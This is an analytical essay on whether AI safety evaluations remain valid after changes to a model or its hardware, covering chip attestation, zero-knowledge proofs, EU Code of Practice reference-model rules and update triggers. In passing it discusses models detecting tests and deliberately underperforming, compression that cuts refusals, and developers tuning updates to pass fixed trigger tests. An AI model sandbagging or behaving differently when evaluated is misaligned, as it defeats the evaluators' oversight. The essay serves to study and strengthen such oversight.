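Even a chip that reproduces every answer exactly can increase the risk if it is faster or cheaper, because users can make more attempts and have the model reason for longer, which often improves results. Suppose M completes a hacking task in 0.5% of attempts, the attempts are independent and the attacker can recognise a success. A budget that buys 100 attempts on accelerator A gives a 39% chance of at least one success. If accelerator B cuts the cost per attempt to a fifth, the same budget buys 500 attempts and the chance rises to 92%.

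An equivalence test would not detect this, because M's success rate per attempt is the same on both chips. Testers should therefore report how many attempts and how much computing time they gave M, and what that cost. If prices fall enough that an attacker can afford much more than the testers used, the developer should repeat the dangerous-capability tests with a larger budget.

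## Could certified chips carry safety assurances from one generation to the next?

When the fictional developer moves M from accelerator A to accelerator B, it may have to run thousands of prompts to show that M still behaves as it did. A certificate for accelerator B could save some of that work. It could also give outsiders evidence they lack about which model a provider is serving. Both benefits depend on which properties of the chip the certificate covers.

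### Three claims about a chip

A certificate could assert that a chip computes correctly. Checking an accelerator's design is difficult even for narrower purposes. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) lists benchmarks and accelerator-specific methods among the field's open questions, and its case study covers only one module of one open-source accelerator. Correct arithmetic would also not be enough to carry safety assurances over, because two chips can both meet their specifications and still round differently. The certificate would have to state that the new chip gives the same results as the old one for a named set of operations. Cooper and colleagues came close to getting identical results on three NVIDIA chips, using specially written kernels.

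The certificate could instead certify that a chip accurately reports what it is running, which would help outsiders identify which model is in use. Or it could certify that a chip enforces a rule, such as running only models on an approved list.

A single search of research papers up to early December 2026 found no proposal to certify accelerators specifically so that model evaluations stay valid, though it may have missed one. The closest match, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), warns that new hardware can change the conditions under which safety constraints hold. It suggests tracking each component's version, where developers reuse it and which security checks it has passed. A chip certificate would need those records, but most existing work is about identifying models or enforcing rules.

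### How attestation works

In attestation, the hardware signs its statement of what it is running with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes NVIDIA's version for GPUs, which works roughly as follows:

1. NVIDIA builds a secret identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. This is the root key, and a chain of certificates links it to NVIDIA.
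2. As the GPU starts, it measures its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, by calculating hashes. It mixes these measurements with its built-in secret to produce a second key, the attestation key.
3. The GPU uses the attestation key to sign a report of the measurements, which identifies its firmware and driver.
4. A verifier checks the certificates and the signature, and compares the measurements with those of approved firmware.

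The computer around the GPU can measure its own software in a similar way. At each stage of start-up it updates a register *r*:

r_k = H(r_{k−1} ‖ H(c_k))

Here c_k is the next piece of software, H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. Changing any piece changes the final value, so one short number can stand for the whole sequence. This procedure is called measured boot. *EnclaveX* (2026) separates the verifier from the relying party, which receives the verifier's findings and may apply a stricter policy before trusting the machine.

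The GPU's report identifies its firmware, but not the model. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) shows how to extend the chain to the model. In its design, the software image contains the expected hashes of the model's weights, configuration and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The start-up program checks the downloaded files against these hashes before the serving software can load them. Because attestation covers the image, it also covers this check. But if M's system prompt or filters sit outside the image, the developer can change them without affecting the report.

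A provider can also make access depend on attestation. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, by noze, describes a scheme that Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs sketched in June 2025. In this scheme, a server releases cryptographic keys only to a machine whose start-up measurements match the expected values, so a machine with altered software would not receive them.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends on the protected hardware, trust in its vendor and up-to-date reference measurements. When the vendor updates the firmware, the GPU's measurements change, and its attestation key can change too because it depends on them. The verifier then has to approve the new measurements and withdraw the old ones. If the old ones stay approved, a provider could reinstall firmware with a known vulnerability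 and still pass.

A certificate for a single firmware version would lapse with every patch, as FIPS validation does for encryption modules. A more practical certificate would cover the chip's design and the vendor's update process, with a public list of accepted firmware versions. The list should also show whether each update affects arithmetic. If an update does, the developer should repeat the equivalence test even though the chip is the same.

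### Running an audit inside protected hardware

Attestation can also cover the evaluation. A developer may not want to give an auditor its weights, and the auditor may not want to reveal test questions that the developer could train on. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, put both inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer whose encrypted memory even the machine's owner cannot read. The method has three steps:

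1. If the model is too large, the developer compresses it inside the environment. The hardware signs a statement linking the hash of the original model to the hash of the compressed copy.
2. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions. The environment runs the test and signs a statement that binds the hashes of all three to the result. It then publishes this statement in a public log.
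3. When the model goes into service, another protected environment checks its hash against the log. For each answer, it signs a statement linking the model, the audit result, the user's prompt and the answer.

This would let users trace a response back to the evaluation of the system that produced it. Abraham and Bucknall looked for a way to do this at nine AI companies and found none.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's protected servers, using a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second and scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A 16-bit copy on an ordinary GPU produced 202 tokens a second and scored 58.9%.

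The paper puts the cost of inference in the protected environment at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but its prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens imply a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches its price for an unprotected CPU. Most of the extra cost comes from using CPUs, and the researchers expect GPUs with protected modes to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

The compression step calls for more caution than the researchers show. They suggest that a developer could deploy the full model and use the signed link to convince others that an audit of the compressed copy is a valid approximation of auditing the full model. But the signature proves only where the copy came from. Kadadekar found that compression can sharply reduce refusals, so the developer would still have to show that the two versions behave alike.

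The method also suits automated benchmarks better than open-ended testing. Experts who spend days adapting their prompts, or agents that need many outside tools, would require a more complicated protected environment.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

Anyone who relies on an attestable audit has to trust the company that makes the protected hardware. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require that trust. It is mathematical evidence that someone carried out a computation correctly, and anyone can check it without seeing secret inputs such as a model's weights.

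*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to evaluation results. Its software translates a model's calculations into a list of equations. The developer runs the benchmark and generates a proof for each output, and each proof includes a hash of the model's weights. The developer can then combine the proofs into one claim, for example that the model with this hash reached a stated accuracy. A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that the same model produced it. The developer can send answers immediately and generate the proofs afterwards.

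Proving a large model's computations was impractical in 2024. Proving one step of text generation by a tiny model with 250,000 weights took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte key. Proving has since become much faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove the processing of 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took about 131 seconds for the operations it covers in a 512-token audit of a model that size.

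Two systems from November 2026 go further. Anthropic's FlashProve can prove that a particular model produced a reply without revealing the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports FlashProve's performance on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves complete replies from models with about 30 billion weights.

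| System | Model tested | Reported proving speed | GPU time compared with ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 110 tokens a second on one GPU | About 72–94 times |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU | 41–50 times |

The figures are not directly comparable because the models, hardware and baselines differ. FlashProve's proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Preparing the model takes 39 minutes, and this preparation covers about 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proposed uses include letting evaluators confirm that the public receives the model they tested and helping regulators who require approved models.

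Sable costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so proving a benchmark of 10,000 such requests would cost about $640. But evaluations of agents can use far more computing. At 72 times the usual GPU time, fully proving a test that uses $10,000 of computing would cost $720,000.

Spot checks are cheaper. If a provider substitutes another model for 1% of its answers, 300 random challenges give a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. At Sable's price, they would cost about $19. Sable is intended for open-weight models because it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

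Both systems also remove much of the uncertainty about rounding. They replace the model's usual arithmetic with an exact integer calculation in which every rounding step is fixed. Any chip that performs this calculation correctly gives the same answer. If evaluators tested the integer version of M and the developer served that version, moving from accelerator A to B would no longer put M's answers in doubt. This is the most direct of these methods for carrying a result from one chip generation to the next.

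The developer would have to adopt the integer version before the evaluation, because it differs slightly from the original model. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely token at only 86.3% of positions, although two integer Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of their originals on MMLU. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every token. An optional check allows such differences but gives weaker assurance.

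FlashProve is still a research prototype. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, and its proofs do not cover random sampling, which commercial services commonly use. Anthropic has not guaranteed that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code match exactly.

### What a matching hash cannot establish

An attestation or proof can establish that

H(model in service) = H(model tested)

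The evaluators' findings therefore describe the model in service, provided the rest of the deployed system also matches, but the findings could still be wrong. If M behaved well because it detected the test, or if the testers used too little elicitation, the hardware would still sign the misleading score. South and colleagues acknowledge that their proof "is only as useful as the evaluation itself".

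*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that attestation can tie a single signed answer to a particular machine and model version without showing that the model would always give that answer.

A successor has different weights and therefore a different hash, so it needs behavioural evidence. For each change the developer might make to M, attestation or proofs could settle some questions and leave others to testers:

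| Change | What attestation or proofs could establish | What testers would still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| (a) New system prompt | Which prompt is in service, if attestation covers it | Whether M's refusals or actions have changed |
| (b) Compression | That the compressed file came from M | Whether it behaves as M did |
| (c) Accelerator B | That B runs M's weights and, with exact integer arithmetic, gives the same answers | Without exact arithmetic, whether failure rates have shifted |
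| (d) Medical fine-tuning | That the new weights came from M through a recorded process | What the training changed, inside and outside medicine |
| (e) Successor | Which model is in service | Whether any of the old findings still hold |

Proving the origin of a fine-tuned model is still slow. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

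### Chips that enforce rules

Some researchers want chips to prevent forbidden uses as well as report what they run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEG, a system that adds a *guarantee processor*, which monitors the accelerator and checks its use against rules, and a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering. One rule could allow a chip to serve a model only if a public log contained a valid evaluation for that model's hash. If accelerators A and B both enforced this rule, the requirement would still apply after a switch from A to B, but enforcing it would not show whether the old evaluation was good enough for a successor.

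The guarantee processor's rules are software, so an update can change them without a new chip. The designers want the system to be open source, which would let outsiders inspect those rules. The chip would also need to reject unauthorised updates, normally by accepting only those signed with a recognised key. If the chip maker alone held that key, it could change the rules on its own. A chip could instead require signatures from, say, three of five named bodies, including regulators in different countries. This would make abuse harder, but it could delay an urgent security fix.

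Older chips would receive weaker protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers hardware built into new accelerators, hardware added to existing ones, and changes to firmware or software alone. A firmware update could reach many chips already in data centres, but it cannot add a guarantee processor to chips that lack one. Owners could add seals that reveal tampering, though someone would have to inspect them.

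In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose a stricter approach. Each program would come with a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification, and "provably compliant hardware", such as a GPU that runs only this "proof-carrying code", would block any program without a valid proof. The proof concerns the program and its specification, so it could move to any new chip that enforced the same rules.

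Separate secure hardware, running a "provable meta-contract", would control how people create and update the rules. Updates would have to meet conditions set in advance, but somebody would still have to choose those conditions and decide whose authorisation counts. Chips without the proof check could still run anything, so the scheme would work only if their owners replaced them or regulators restricted their use.

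The proposal is also a poor fit for M, because M is a file of learned weights with no proof attached, and nobody has written a formal specification that separates harmless biology questions from help with a weapon. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to write new programs that carry proofs. If that worked, it would replace many evaluations instead of keeping old ones valid.

### Objections to certified chips

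Someone with physical access and enough skill may be able to defeat protected hardware. According to noze, NVIDIA says its H100 does not protect against "sophisticated physical attacks", so inspections and outside tests of the model's answers would still be useful.

Companies also own many accelerators that lack the necessary features. NVIDIA introduced its protected GPU mode with the Hopper generation, so the older A100 can't produce the same reports. A regulator could begin by requiring attestation only for the most capable models, which developers mostly run on recent chips. Cryptographic proofs can help with other hardware because they don't depend on a key built into the accelerator. A provider could serve the integer version of M on an old chip and generate the proof on another machine.

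Certification could also strengthen dominant chip makers. If a regulator accepted only NVIDIA's attestation, a developer using Google's or Amazon's chips would have to switch suppliers. An open standard that several vendors could meet would reduce this risk. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each user can choose which vendor to trust. But every extra platform holds the weights and test questions, so a flaw in any one platform could leak both.

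The most serious objection is that enforcement concentrates power. Whoever controls the rules on the world's accelerators could shut out competitors or cut off another country. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe control over hardware as a way to limit how fast frontier AI advances. Dividing the keys among several bodies helps only if those bodies don't act together against everyone else.

Safety assurances can carry over without that power, as long as the regulator has a trustworthy report of whether M is still in service. If the report shows another model, the regulator can use ordinary law. It therefore makes sense to certify attestation first and leave enforcement for cases where a report would come too late.

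### Chip security law in late 2026

American lawmakers are close to requiring security mechanisms on exported AI chips, but their aim is to prevent smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's annual defence bill included the act, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders cleared the act for the final defence bill in early December. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

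The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad or monitoring where they are held. The House committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections could be enough. Chip makers would also have to notify the government if they suspected diversion, according to the Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

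Some location checks use the same built-in keys as attestation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known location sends a signal and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than about 1,500 kilometres from the server.

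In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could comply. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits.

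A separate Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November. It requires export licences for advanced chips depending on their destination and use, including for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

These measures concern where chips are and who may use them. None of the provisions described in these accounts would certify a chip's arithmetic or link a deployed model to its safety evaluation. The Chip Security Act could still make attestation more common. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House committee's version would have the Commerce Department study further safeguards. But the department could also choose periodic inspections, which would not show which model a chip is running.

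## Which model changes require a new evaluation under current rules?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and reduce the risks they find. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which includes a rule on when an earlier model's safety assessment can replace part of a new one. Other rules only set out when changing a model creates new duties, and most of them depend on words such as "material" or "substantial" that have no numerical definition.

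### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary document drafted by independent experts. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. A company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

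The Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Before releasing such a model, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them with model evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and assesses the model again. It then explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body.

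Under the Code, signatories need not repeat any part of a model's earlier assessments that is "still appropriate", but the Code has no test for deciding which parts qualify. It is more precise about comparisons between two models.

### Safe reference models

The Code allows a developer to compare a new model with a *safe reference model*, whose risk counts as acceptable. The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. Under Appendix 2.1, a model can be a reference if it meets three conditions:

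1. It was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

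Appendix 2.2 then sets the conditions for calling the new model "similarly safe or safer":

1. The developer has looked for ways the new model could cause harm and foresees none that differ materially from those for the reference.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant light-weight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially raise the risk.
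3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

A model that qualifies is exempt from independent external evaluation before release. This exemption saves the most time, because the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The developer also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its Model Report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer no longer has to update the report every six months.

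The rule exempts a model from outside scrutiny, but the developer must still assess the new model itself, run its own evaluations and send the AI Office a Model Report justifying the comparison.

A reference model can lose its status, for example if an incident shows that its risk was never acceptable. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it had skipped. Appendix 2 does not require the developer to withdraw the dependent model in the meantime, so users could spend the full six months, a long time for a frontier model, relying on a comparison that the developer knows has failed. The developer's other duties still apply, including the duty to restrict or recall a model whose own risk it finds unacceptable.

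The fictional developer of M could use this rule for its compressed copy of M, since the Code compares individual versions of a model. The developer could rarely use it for a successor, because it would build the successor to score higher than M. The Code's explicit carry-over rule is therefore most useful for smaller, cheaper or less capable models, and least useful for the models whose risks are hardest to predict.

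### Weak points in the comparison

A model released before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code. Its developer may never have sent the AI Office a report or let an outsider test it, yet the developer of a newer model can skip external evaluation if the two models are similar. One defence of this rule is that long use may already have revealed any serious dangers in the older models, although a lack of reported harm is weaker evidence of safety than a test designed to find those dangers, especially for rare events such as an attempt to build a biological weapon.

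This loophole should matter less with time. A new model cannot score materially higher than its reference, and by late 2026 the leading models are far more capable than anything on sale in mid-2025. The old references now mainly help developers of weaker models. They could still matter if developers can use a model that passed one comparison as the reference for the next.

The reliance on light-weight benchmarks is likely to last longer. The Code requires these benchmarks to be at least state of the art but does not name any, and a quick test can miss a change in behaviour. For example, Kadadekar found that some compressed models refused far fewer harmful requests even though their quality scores stayed about the same. A developer that compared only capability scores could have judged these models similar to the originals.

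The condition about other differences might not catch the problem, because it covers only differences that are *known*. A developer that had not compared refusals closely might not know of any. Its own full evaluation should reveal a large drop, but no independent evaluator would have to check that it did.

If the reference model answers nearly every benchmark question correctly, a much stronger model can't score much higher. A low score can also be misleading, because a model might recognise the test and deliberately underperform. The Code lists this as a form of deception and requires developers to minimise its risk in their main evaluations, but a light-weight benchmark gives them less opportunity to detect it.

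### Could small increases add up?

Suppose M completes the full assessment. Its developer treats a new version, M2, as similarly safe to M, and later treats M3 as similarly safe to M2. If each comparison allows a rise of up to ε in the benchmark score *s*, then after *n* comparisons the score could be as high as

s₀ + nε

where s₀ is M's score. The developer would have kept to the limit every time, even though the newest version was much more capable than M.

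Statistical noise makes such a rise hard to notice. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the difference in score between two models that each answer about half correctly has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, if their results are independent. A true rise of 2 points would usually look like noise. After five such updates, the total rise would be 10 points, more than four times the standard error, so a direct comparison with M would easily reveal it.

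The Code allows this chain only if M2 can be a reference, which the text does not settle. A reference released after the Code's publication must have gone through the full assessment. M2 arguably did, because the exemptions are part of the process and its developer did everything the process required. But when a model's own reference loses its status, the Code requires the developer to complete the "previously exempted" parts of the assessment. This wording suggests that M2's assessment was incomplete, in which case the developer would have to compare M3 with M.

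It is also unclear what should happen to M3 if M turns out to be unsafe. M2's developer would have six months to act, but Appendix 2 does not expressly extend M2's loss of status to M3.

The Code's one safeguard against this kind of drift is that it requires the developer to check the model against capability-based risk tiers before each release. These tiers stay fixed when the reference changes, so an accumulated increase should eventually put the model in a higher tier, if the developer's own tests are good enough to detect it.

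The AI Office could also count small changes together, as Common Criteria does, by requiring developers to compare every new version with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that outsiders evaluated. This would take little extra work because the benchmarks are lightweight, but the developer would have to keep the externally evaluated version available.

### When a developer must update its Model Report

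Measure 7.6 of the Code covers changes to a model already on the market. The developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. The Code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions the developer listed in advance has occurred. Every Model Report must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.
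- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Better test methods or other developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

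The list covers all three conditions for carry-over, and it includes events that don't change the model. The first example is the most promising for a certificate, because the developer has to name its re-evaluation triggers before it has an incentive to dismiss them. It resembles the proposal by Brundage and colleagues for certificates that become invalid when their assumptions change. But the developer chooses the triggers and could choose ones that are unlikely to occur.

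To update the report, the developer must repeat the full assessment process, but it can reuse the parts that remain appropriate. If the developer's own change to the model triggered the update, the developer must finish the assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time". The developer then gives the AI Office the new report within five business days of approving it, with a version number and an explanation of what changed.

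This timing works well for urgent repairs. If attackers find a way around M's filter, the discovery may require a new report, but a better filter does not itself undermine the case for M's safety, so the developer can install it at once and finish the report afterwards. Under the FIPS rules for encryption software, by contrast, a repaired module is unvalidated until someone reviews it.

For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. A developer that releases successors quickly may therefore rarely have to send a six-month update.

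Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose themselves. These can depend on time, training compute (the amount of computation used in training), stage of development, number of users, computing time per answer or access to tools. Each signatory, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, must describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework. The Code does not require signatories to choose the same points, so two companies could make the same change and only one would have to test it straight away.

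### The one-third compute threshold

Companies often modify models that other companies developed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when such a company takes on a developer's legal duties. In principle, it does so if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, the Commission uses the compute spent on the modification:

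C_modification > ⅓ × C_original

If the company doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

The guidelines estimate training compute for many language models as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose M has 400 billion weights and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The estimate is 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is one third of that, or 1.6 × 10²⁵. A hospital that fine-tunes M on a billion tokens of medical text uses about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/6,700 of the threshold.

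The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. A company that exceeds it when modifying a model like M must notify the Commission, evaluate the new version and reduce its risks.

Compute is a poor guide to whether an old safety result still holds, though it is easy to measure. Compression can sharply reduce refusals with little or no training, and a developer could deliberately teach a model to comply with dangerous requests in a short fine-tuning run. The Commission calls the compute threshold an indicator and promises to revise it as necessary, so a regulator could still object to a small modification that clearly raised the risk. But few companies are likely to investigate a change that uses thousands of times less compute than the threshold.

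*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to decide whether a modified model should count as new. Regulators could measure the change in its behaviour directly, by comparing capability profiles or answers to individual questions, or they could use proxies such as the compute and data used for the modification. The one-third threshold is such a proxy. The series that includes this study informed the guidelines, according to the Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025). Comparing individual answers would also reveal negative flips, but it would cost more and require an agreed set of questions.

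The guidelines treat everything a model's original developer does to it after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) emphasises that the one-third threshold never applies to the original developer. M is therefore still legally the same model after its developer compresses it or fine-tunes it on medical questions.

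Even when the law treats an updated model as the same model, the old evaluation may no longer apply. The developer must assess the model's risks continuously, and a material change requires a new report. But a regulator cannot tell from a model's legal identity which version was tested.

The broad definition also affects deadlines. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply this deadline throughout a model's life. A developer could therefore argue that the 2027 deadline still applies to a version of such a model that it trained further in 2026, provided it did not start a new main training run. For newer models, the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

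The AI Act has separate rules for complete AI systems, such as a medical product built on M. A "substantial modification" can require a new assessment of the product, although changes that the developer planned and had assessed in advance are exempt. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that these rules are hard to apply to general-purpose models and agents because their intended purpose is difficult to define. A system can also move into a higher risk category without any technical change if someone starts using it for a more sensitive purpose.

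### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before deploying "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier ...". This wording is quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and the timing is from the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law firm ZwillGen notes that this duty covers all frontier developers, while some of the law's other duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

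SB 53 requires a report when a model is "substantially modified", but the report does not necessarily involve a new evaluation. The law sets no numerical threshold for that term and instead requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. Outsiders can therefore check a company's decisions against its own criteria, but a company that sets a high threshold will publish fewer reports.

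New York's RAISE Act, another state law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers planning updates for next year will also have to check its terms.

### Sorting updates by type

Two proposals would replace general words such as "material" with more specific triggers. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes sorting updates by type. It draws on research by the nonprofit The Future Society, which examined 143 updates that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI announced between October 2023 and January 2025. The researchers judged that 61.1% could increase systemic risk, through new features, greater capabilities or wider deployment. Only 4.8% focused on improving safety or security.

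The article recommends a comprehensive risk assessment when an update expands a model's capabilities, adds a feature such as web search, or brings the model to a new platform. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools could get a simplified assessment or none. Regulators should encourage safety improvements.

The advantage of this scheme is that a developer can classify an update before running any tests. But the 61.1% figure is based on the type of each update, not on measured harm. If all of these updates needed a comprehensive assessment, the five companies would have had to complete about 87 in 16 months, or roughly one per company per month. An evaluation of 20 business days would take nearly the whole month.

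Sorting changes by type can also rely too much on the developer's intentions. The article's opening example, a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively agreeable, might have passed as a minor improvement before its effects were known. Safety improvements can have unexpected effects too, as Swanda and colleagues found with retrained filters. The article acknowledges that the difficulty is defining and measuring changes so that a large jump in capability does not pass as a small one.

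### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall instead propose triggers based on what a change does to the deployed system. *Silent Updates* sets out three, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | Examples | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores shift beyond a threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability appears | Full re-evaluation |
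| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, filters, routing, tools, document retrieval, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger covers changes that do not alter the model's weights, and many rules do not cover such changes. It also suits urgent fixes, because the provider only has to record them. The researchers give their numerical thresholds as examples and do not settle which behaviours should count or how to set the limits.

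Giving M a new tool activates the component trigger, which requires only disclosure. A tool that adds a dangerous capability also triggers full re-evaluation, but someone has to test the new combination to find out whether it does. The Code is safer here because it lists access to additional tools as a possible ground for a new report. Abraham and Bucknall could fix this problem by requiring a short capability test after every important component change.

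Developers may also optimise for the trigger tests, an objection that Abraham and Bucknall raise themselves. If M's answers to a fixed set of 500 prompts determine whether it needs an expensive re-evaluation, the developer has a reason to keep those answers stable even while M's other behaviour changes. This need not involve dishonesty, since engineers might simply fix whatever the tests flag and release the update once nothing is flagged.

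Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders hold some of them in private, but expect these measures only to reduce the problem. Scores on the old and new tests cannot be compared, so testers would have to run both versions of the model on the new tests. They could do that only if the provider kept the old snapshot available.

The proposal fits models that a provider serves through an API. Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can modify copies on their own machines. The researchers leave that case to future work.

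### The five changes under these rules

The table assumes that M poses systemic risk under EU law, that SB 53 covers it, and that its developer has signed the Code and makes every change itself. The entries for SB 53 are interpretations, because the law does not list these changes.

| Change | EU Code of Practice | Commission's guidelines | SB 53 | Abraham and Bucknall's triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
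| (a) New system prompt | New Model Report if the edit materially undermines the safety case | Same model | Probably no new report | Disclosure, and re-evaluation if refusals shift enough |
| (b) Compression | New report if behaviour changes materially. The copy may count as similarly safe to M | Same model | Unclear | Depends on the measured change |
| (c) Accelerator B | New report if behaviour changes materially or users get much more computing time | Same model | Probably no new report | Drift trigger if answers change enough |
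| (d) Medical fine-tuning | New report if the training or the new uses change the risk materially | Same model. A customer doing this would almost certainly stay below one-third | Depends on whether the change is "substantial" | Depends on the measured change |
| (e) Successor | Full assessment before release | New model, because it has a new main training run | New transparency report | Re-evaluation if capabilities shift enough |

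Only the successor clearly requires a new assessment under EU law and a new report in California. For the other four, the developer must first determine whether the change is material, which usually requires testing the new version against the old one. The rules then determine how much further work is required, and the developer is usually the first to decide what they require.

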